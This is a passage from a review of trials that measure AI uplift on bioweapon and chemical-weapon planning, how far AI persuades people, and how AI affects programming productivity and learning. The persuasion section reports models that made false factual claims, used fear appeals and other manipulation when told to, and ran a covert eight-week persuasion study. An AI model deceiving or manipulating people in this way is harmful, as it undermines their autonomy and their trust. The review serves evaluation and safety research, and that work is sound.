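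The same card reports ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model's ratio uses a different control group, so the ratios don't reliably show steady progress. The figures imply control averages of about 0.34 for Opus 4.5, 0.27 for Opus 4 and 0.31 for Sonnet 3.7. Measured against the Sonnet 3.7 controls, Opus 4.5 would have scored about 2.2 times as high, which is above the threshold of 2. Anthropic had a good reason to use separate controls, since the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4 groups had two. But because the ratio for Opus 4.5 is either 1.97 or about 2.2 depending on the control group, it can't establish whether the model has passed 2.

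The groups were also tiny. The Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without, and the card reports the result without an uncertainty interval. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.9 SD to be statistically significant.

The trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic described in 2026, compared 12 biologists using the model with 6 who had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model's users wrote significantly better protocols than the controls and averaged 4.3 critical failures. None produced a complete protocol. Secondary accounts give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. The text of Anthropic's card for the model does not state either score, so they presumably come from its chart. *Section 2*, an independent summary of the card, gives a control average of 0.27 instead, which would make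 the ratio about 2.4.

Comparisons between models are no more reliable. Ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 reported in the card for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may not be worse, since its users had three days to finish instead of four, and a few unusual participants could produce a gap of that size. Working alone, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts, about the same as the biologists who used it, so it is hard to tell how much the biologists added, as with the novices' written answers.

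Anthropic reports no control group for some of the exercises it calls uplift trials. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and five teams of three did something similar with Claude Mythos 5, a later model. Graders found serious gaps in every plan. Without results from a control group, readers can't tell how much the models contributed to the plans.

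The Mythos 5 card describes one comparison with a control group, in chemistry. Seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but gives no effect size.

The result Anthropic treated as its strongest warning about Mythos 5 came from a harmless task, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model can substitute for specialist knowledge, which may be right. But every team had the model, so nobody knows how far apart they would have been without it. Even if all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

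### The trials side by side

The intervals in percentage points are calculated from the published counts. "Internet" means internet access without AI.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Control group | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Accuracy of written plan, 0 to 10 | Internet | +0.88 (biologists), +0.25 (students) | Not significant |
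| RAND, 2024 | Teams of mixed expertise | Quality of written plan | Internet | Slightly negative with one model, slightly positive with another | Not significant |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Teams of two | Quality of written plan | Internet | No significant uplift | Not stated |
| Hong and colleagues, main outcome | 153 novices | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Internet | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
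| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | Same 153 novices | Completing one laboratory task | Internet | +14 percentage points | −2 to 28 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled | Same 153 novices | Success on a typical laboratory task | Internet | Risk ratio 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Completing a laboratory task at the first attempt | Internet | +40 percentage points | −16 to 73 |
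| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on written and coding tasks | Internet | Odds ratio 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 biologists | Score for written protocol | Internet | 1.97 times the control average | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 18 biologists | Score for written protocol | Internet | About 1.7 times the control average, from secondary accounts | Not stated |
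| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 10 chemists | Graded written work on chemical weapons | Internet | "Significant uplift", no figure | Not stated |

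## How far do conversations with AI move opinions and behaviour?

Persuasion trials are much larger than the biology trials, so their estimates are far more precise. An AI model that argues for a political position in a written chat moves participants' opinions by an average of about 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and 3 to 4 of those points remain a month later. American voters' views of presidential candidates move less, and effects on actions range from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points.

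### What persuasion achieves without AI

In American general elections, letters, phone calls and doorstep visits hardly change how people vote. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, examined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice is zero. Some campaigns that contacted voters long before election day did change opinions in surveys taken soon afterwards, but those changes faded.

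Advertisements do slightly better in tests that measure opinion immediately. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about 1 point out of 100, and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points.

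People are much easier to persuade in a written chat about a policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 132 members of the British public to argue for assigned positions in online chats with other paid participants. These chats moved the other participants' opinions by 4.7 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. A trial of AI in this setting should therefore find an effect of several points even if the model argues no better than an ordinary person.

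### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg also led the largest persuasion trial so far, with colleagues from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted with one of 19 AI models that argued for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

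Across all the set-ups, the average effect was 9.4 points. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinions by about 1 point. The best-known commercial models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, moved them by 8 to 12 points. Participants who initially disagreed with the model's position moved further, by 15.2 points on average, partly because their opinions started further from that position.

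Conversations with AI models moved opinions more than messages written by the same models. A 200-word message moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with these models moved opinions by about 3 to 3.6 points more than the messages.

Comparing these effects with those in other fields requires the standard deviation of the ratings. The precision of the study's regression estimates implies that it is about 22 points, which makes the average effect 0.43 SD, close to the 90th percentile of Kraft's education trials. The same change in opinion would be about 0.6 SD if it were divided instead by the spread that remains after adjusting for each person's first rating, which is only about 15 points.

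### What makes a model more persuasive

The researchers varied the size of the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about the participant.

| Change | Extra effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
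| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but this was clear only among models that the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, the estimated gain from ten times the computation was 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). Their developers had adapted them by different, undisclosed methods, which can hide the effect of size. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points that the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

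Post-training adapts a model after its initial training. The most successful post-training method in the trial used a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most, and sent that reply. It raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without access to the largest models can therefore get much of the same persuasive power from a small one.

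Personalization added at most 1 point in any version tested, although fears about AI persuasion often centre on it. The researchers gave models the participant's first rating and reasons, and sometimes also their age, party and other details.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect much better. Across the instructions tested, each additional claim was associated with an estimated 0.3-point larger effect. Telling the model to listen to the participant's views at length before arguing, a technique human canvassers use, reduced the effect by 1.5 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

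When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling one model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

The most persuasive combinations of these features moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, or about 0.7 SD, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The researchers used separate parts of the data to choose the combinations and to measure their effect, so the estimate isn't inflated by picking the highest of many results. It is based on 500 conversations and has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way. These conversations averaged 22.5 factual claims, of which 30% were inaccurate.

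### Why candidates can be harder to move than issues

Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 voters to talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Both effects are larger than an advertisement's effect of about 1 point, but well below the 15.2 points that opponents moved on the British policy issues. The British comparison is fairer because those people also began on the other side.

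One likely reason is that American voters already knew a lot about the candidates, so a model had little new to tell them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Voters' views of a candidate also depend on party loyalty, character and many policies, and a good argument about one policy may not affect the rest. In policy trials, researchers can choose topics on which opinions have room to move. For the first part of the British trial, the researchers picked ten issues with moderate public support so that few participants would start at either end of the scale.

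Voters' opinions of candidates are not always hard to change, though. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found effects of about 10 points among voters who had opposed the candidate the model argued for. An evaluator who expects 2 to 4 points for a contest between two famous candidates in a polarized country should expect larger effects elsewhere.

### AI against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI directly with human persuaders, and found the two about equally persuasive on average. The 12 estimates, from 17,422 participants, averaged 0.02 SD in AI's favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

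The pooled result of 0.02 SD is consistent with an effect of 10 points because the control groups differ. Suppose people who discuss nothing political rate a policy at 50, while people who talk with either a human advocate or an AI model rate it at 60. The AI's effect is 10 points compared with no persuasion and zero compared with the human advocate. If opinions vary as much as in the British trial, 0.02 SD is a difference of less than half a point, with an interval from about −1 to 2 points.

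The pooled average is a poor guide to current models in conversation. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and several used GPT-3, a model from 2020. Some measured how persuasive people thought a message was, which may differ from how much it persuaded them. About three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies, so individual comparisons can lie well outside the interval for the average. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, topic and type of conversation, but they warn that with only 12 estimates their analysis may have fitted noise.

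Newer models have since beaten people by clear margins. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues offered human persuaders training time and cash prizes of up to £1,000. The strongest persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Most later returned after spending eight hours with a tool that showed how the AI would have answered in their past conversations.

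| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points in this setting. That is higher than most figures in the 2025 trial, but the difference doesn't measure how much models improved in between, because the debaters had picked issues that were easy to argue. The comparison with humans is fairer, since everyone argued about the same issues.

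The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). A chat window suits AI particularly well, so the lead might be smaller in settings where people don't want to read long replies.

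### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI models asked them to take actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, far more than the campaign experiments would suggest. The researchers found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can get people to act has to measure their actions.

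One of the experiments with human persuaders compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In chats on behalf of Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective at raising real money, but this ratio doesn't show the amounts raised.

Google DeepMind found smaller effects on actions in nine studies of its Gemini 3 Pro model. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a choice of food supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest discussed the topic with the AI, which had instructions either to argue for one side without deceiving anyone or to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear.

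The percentages below come from the published counts. "Reversed" covers people who ended on the side the cards or the AI favoured after starting on the other side. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or already on the favoured side and moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI told to argue | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
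| Policy: opinion reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: offered money to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: preference reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment: staked a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
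| Supplement: preference reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplement: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Supplement: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Supplement: gave up pay for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

AI changed beliefs more than it changed actions. The clearest effects on actions were about 5 to 7 percentage points for the petition and 8 to 10 for staking the bonus. The differences for advisers, political donations and trial packs were small enough to be due to chance.

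Even the petition figure partly reflects the change in opinion. Each participant saw a petition that matched their final view, and only signatures on the AI's side counted. Moving people to that side therefore raised the number of signatures even if the AI made nobody more willing to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition result may be larger because their models argued for the action itself. Their control group may also have received less persuasion than DeepMind's control group, which read one-sided arguments.

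When told to manipulate people, the AI used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% when told only to argue, but the effects on policy opinions and actions were about the same. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for a trial with people. The instruction to manipulate did make a difference to preferences about supplements.

Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between countries. Differences were statistically significant in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, but in only five of the 12 between Britain and the United States. Indian participants were more likely to take the political and health actions, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because these comparisons include everyone in a country, even those who only read cards, they show that people in India responded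 differently to the tasks as a whole, but not whether AI had a larger or smaller effect on them.

### What the control group received

The supplement results show how much the control group matters. An AI instructed to manipulate reversed the preferences of 55% of the people who had started on the other side, compared with 49% on policy. Yet its measured effect was about half as large as on policy, because the control group's cards about supplements, which presented their arguments as reviews by other users, were also very persuasive. An evaluator who saw only the difference between the groups might conclude that AI is weak on health topics.

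The next table gives several of the results in standard deviations, based on the 22-point spread from the British trial for opinion ratings and on the odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Effect of AI | Compared with | Reported result | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most persuasive set-ups, policy opinions | No persuasion | 15.9 points | 0.72 SD |
| GPT-4o, policy opinions | No persuasion | 8.8 points | 0.40 SD |
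| GPT-4o, policy opinions | A written message by the same model | 2.9 points | 0.13 SD |
| Models of 2025 and 2026, policy opinions | Elite debaters | 4.6 points | 0.21 SD |
| Gemini 3 Pro told to manipulate, investment preference reversed | One-sided cards | Odds ratio 3.44 | 0.68 SD |
| Gemini 3 Pro told to manipulate, policy opinion reversed | One-sided cards | Odds ratio 2.10 | 0.41 SD |
| Gemini 3 Pro told to manipulate, petition signed | One-sided cards | Odds ratio 1.34 | 0.16 SD |

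The two GPT-4o rows describe the same conversations, but the effect is three times as large when compared with no message as when compared with a short text that anyone could post or print. The comparison with no message is useful for judging how much influence a model can have at all. A comparison with existing methods, such as the short text, is better for judging what a campaign or a foreign government would gain by switching to chatbots.

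### After a month, and outside the survey

In most persuasion trials, participants give their second rating within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points in one set of conversations (36% remained) and from 9.0 to 3.8 points in another (42% remained). A lasting effect of 3 or 4 points is about 0.15 SD, still well above the immediate effect of advertisements.

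The advantage of conversation over a written message did not last. Opinions were still 3.2 points higher among people who had talked with GPT-4o and 3.0 points higher among those who had only read its message. The intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of a point or more either way, but an evaluator who cares about lasting change has little reason to assume that talking with a chatbot works much better than reading a written message.

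Changes in other beliefs may last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a model argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. It may have lasted because the model could answer the specific evidence each person gave, whereas on many political issues people hear new arguments from both sides every week.

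The participants in these trials also differ from the public in ways that probably raise the effects. They were paid to take part and gave a model several minutes of attention. In the British trial, weighting the results to match the population's age, sex and education made no real difference, but weighting cannot show how people would behave if nobody paid them to listen. Many would never start the conversation, which matters for any estimate of the effect on a whole population. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. A control group does not remove this problem, because only the people who heard the arguments know which answer that is.

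Field trials avoid much of this, but few have been run so far. The most direct evidence is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Its result is closer to what Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact than to the 10 points found in a paid survey, even though the AI had eight weeks rather than nine minutes of chat. This is a reason to expect much smaller effects in daily life than in the survey trials, though one experiment cannot settle how large they are.

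## How much does AI assistance improve work and learning?

AI cut task time by more than half in one programming experiment and slowed the work down in another. Both results can be right, because the effect depends heavily on the task and on what the researchers measure. Programmers with AI write far more code but release only somewhat more software. Students who learn programming with AI do much better than other students in exams if they can keep using it, and about the same if they can't. Most of this evidence comes from programming, which leaves a detailed electronic record of who did what and when.

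### Set tasks and developers' own projects

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked recruited developers to write a basic web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, needed 55.8% less time than those without it, so they worked about 2.3 times as fast. The task suited AI well because it was short and self-contained, and the model had probably been trained on many similar programs.

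Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of work, changing large existing programs, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Working for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, they recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to big open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

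Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The tasks took two hours on average.

The researchers randomly assigned tasks instead of people, so they could compare each developer's work with and without AI. They also adjusted for how long the developer had expected each task to take. Both steps reduced noise, which allowed a trial with 16 people to produce a usable estimate. The developers defined the tasks before the random assignment, so AI could not improve the result merely by leading them to write longer code or split one job into several.

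Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Developers and outside experts had forecast that AI would save time, and even after finishing, the developers believed it had cut their time by 20%. The interval only just excludes zero, so the true slowdown may well be smaller than 19%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. Many of the five were specific to this setting, so the result is a poor guide to programming in general.

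*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between laboratory tasks and real projects. It pooled 16 estimates of programmers' productivity from studies published between 2022 and 2025. The average effect was 0.33 SD overall (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). By setting, it was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, 0.19 SD in companies and 0.01 SD in open-source projects. Only the laboratory figure was clearly different from zero.

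The overall average is therefore a poor forecast for any single trial. Given the variation that Maier and colleagues report, the true effect in a new study would probably fall between about −0.6 and 1.3 SD. Study quality may also matter. Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 SD and the others 0.50 SD, although that difference could be due to chance.

In a statistical check, less precise studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that null results are missing. Maier and colleagues think real differences between settings are the likelier cause, because a second check showed no sign of missing studies. The two explanations are hard to tell apart if the less precise studies are also the laboratory ones.

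The pooled effect stayed near 0.33 SD as newer studies were added, which Maier and colleagues take as a sign that better models have not brought larger gains. This is weak evidence, because a running average that includes every old study changes slowly. Their search also ended in December 2025, before most research on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

### When developers will not work without AI

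In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

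Suppose, for example, that a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and that AI halves the time for a third of them and saves 5% on the rest. The average saving across all the tasks is 20%. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI saves 5%, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers held back from the trial were of this second kind, the trial missed some of the largest gains.

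Time per task also became harder to define. A developer who hands a task to an AI agent may work on something else until the agent finishes, and it is unclear which task that time should count toward.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

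This solves the problem of refusals, and the fixed task prevents developers from choosing what to submit. But the result is only the gain from one model to another, not from having AI at all. Evaluators could in principle multiply these ratios across generations of models to estimate the total gain, but any errors would multiply too, and the ratio for one task might not hold for another.

In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been about their own speed. Tools have improved since that trial, so a threefold speed-up is not impossible for some work, but self-reports are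 too unreliable to use as a benchmark for effect sizes.

### Five participants who were also the authors

A very small trial can still produce a very small P value. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked on CORE-Bench, a set of test problems that involve rerunning the code behind published research. The best AI agents now score close to 100% on these problems, and the paper studied whether such agents also save researchers time when rerunning such code.

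The participants, five of the study's authors, made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, half with an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and half without AI. The attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long (P = 0.002), and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.7. The real ratio may be higher, since five of the 25 attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the AI-assisted attempts did.

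A gap that large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the P value doesn't rule out other problems. The participants knew the study's purpose and which condition they were in, and someone who expects AI to help may work a little less urgently without it. All five had master's degrees in data science and experience of this kind of work, so the result may not carry over to other researchers. The team took some precautions, including random assignment and a rule that nobody reproduced a paper they had come across while choosing papers for the study.

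Nadgir and colleagues also measured time rather than correctness. They had no verified answers to check the reproductions against, so they could not tell whether the AI-assisted work was as accurate.

In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did everything after the initial set-up by itself, so the trial came close to measuring how long the agent took. If the researchers had counted only the minutes that required a person's attention, as METR did in its pilot, the measured time saving might have been much larger.

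### From code written to software used

Speeding up one stage of a job helps only as far as the other stages can keep up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this across the stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They looked at tools that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

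Developers save their work in batches called commits. The first kind of tool raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the total increase to 140%, and adding unattended agents took it to 180%. With all three kinds of tool, the gains shrank at each step towards a finished product:

| Measure of output | Level with AI, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
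| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

AI raised output by 30% or by more than 1,600%, depending on the row of the table. Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues found more new products overall in four large online marketplaces for apps and other software since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new products in their first three months.

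They attribute the pattern to the work that humans still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage.

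A simplified version with one AI stage and one human stage, given equal weight, shows what this implies. Both stages start at a level of 1:

final output = [½ × (AI stage)⁻³ + ½ × (human stage)⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from an elasticity of 0.25, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the first stage and the human stage stays at 1, final output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies the first stage by ten, final output rises by 26%, and producing even more code barely increases it further. The equal weights are invented, and AI also helps with later stages, but any work whose stages depend on one another this strongly has a similar ceiling.

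In a non-randomized study, Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because comparison developers from the week of adoption might have been using AI privately. The estimates are too high if people tend to adopt AI when they begin a busy project. The researchers found no sign that the two groups' trends differed before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. A bias shared across measures would also be less likely to explain why the effects fall so steeply from one measure to the next.

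### A company that set out to double its output

Companies often count pull requests, a measure from the middle of that chain. In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 802 of the company's developers. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

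AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This controls for anything that affected everyone at once, such as pressure to meet the target. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12 percentage points of the gain came when a developer began using AI, and the rest built up with use.

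The estimate depends heavily on the method. A looser comparison gave 1.72. Two stricter ones, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, averaged about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither was significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate a benefit that grows over time. Developers chose how much to use AI. Light users gained nothing and the heaviest users roughly tripled their output, though some of the heavy users may have had more work to do.

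When a company rewards a metric, people can raise it without doing more useful work, but the records show little sign of that here. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting jobs into pieces would have made pull requests smaller. Developers also did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Starting to use AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's 2025 trial, which found a slowdown, used only large, mature projects.

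The number of pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review replaced the lost human review. If it misses faults that people would have caught, the measured gain is overstated, because the harm from those faults has yet to appear.

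### What students can do once the AI is gone

AI can raise performance by doing part of the task or by teaching the person something that lasts. A test that allows AI measures both effects together, so isolating what the person has learned requires a test without AI.

Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants in all. Some students learned with AI and others without it, and everyone then took an exam. The average effect was 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Splitting the studies by the rules of the exam gave very different results:

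| Exam rules | Number of studies | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group could use AI in the exam | 3 | 0.76 SD | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Nobody could use AI in the exam | 7 | −0.06 SD | −0.36 to 0.24 |

An effect of 0.76 SD would rank in the top tenth of Kraft's education trials. But the students in the AI group had the AI's help during the exam and the control group did not, so their scores partly measure the AI's ability to program.

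The overall average of 0.14 SD combines exams taken with AI and exams taken without it, so it depends on how many studies of each kind exist and doesn't describe the effect in either. If every study has equal weight, the average is about 0.19 SD when three of ten studies allow AI in the exam and about 0.51 SD when seven do, even though the effect in each kind of exam is the same. A meta-analysis that mixes the two kinds of exam can therefore report a large benefit for learning even if students retain nothing extra.

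The seven studies without AI in the exam leave open whether AI helps or harms learning. Their interval includes a benefit of 0.20 SD, which Kraft would call large, and even larger harms. Six of the ten studies in the full set also lacked proper random assignment, and most lasted less than ten weeks. Studies were not randomly assigned to allow or exclude AI in the exam, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap in results between the two kinds of exam.

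*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also reports that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. A trial can separate these effects by randomly assigning people to practise with or without AI, then testing everyone both with AI, to measure what they can do with help, and without it, to measure what they have learned.

The relevant outcome for safety depends on whether a person could lose access to the model. Someone who has downloaded an open model can use it at every step, so assisted performance is the relevant outcome. If a company can detect misuse and close the account, the skill the person retains without the model matters more. Human tutoring rarely raises this question because students take exams without their tutors.

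### Outcomes and effects side by side

Figures in brackets are 95% intervals. The interval for reproducing research is calculated from the reported standard error.

| Outcome | Study | Random assignment | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write a basic web server | Peng and colleagues | Yes | 55.8% less |
| Time to reproduce a research result | Nadgir and colleagues | Yes, five authors as participants | 53% less (39% to 63% less) |
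| Time on developers' own tasks, early 2025 | Becker and colleagues | Yes | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Same outcome, from August 2025, returning developers | METR | Yes, but with selective participation | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Same outcome, from August 2025, new recruits | METR | Yes, but with selective participation | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |
| Working speed, as judged by users | METR | No | 3 times as fast |
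| Pull requests per developer | He and colleagues | No | 46% more |
| Commits per developer | Demirer and colleagues | No | 180% more |
| Software releases per developer | Demirer and colleagues | No | 30% more |
| Programming exam, AI allowed | Maier and colleagues | In some studies | 0.76 SD (0.24 to 1.28) |
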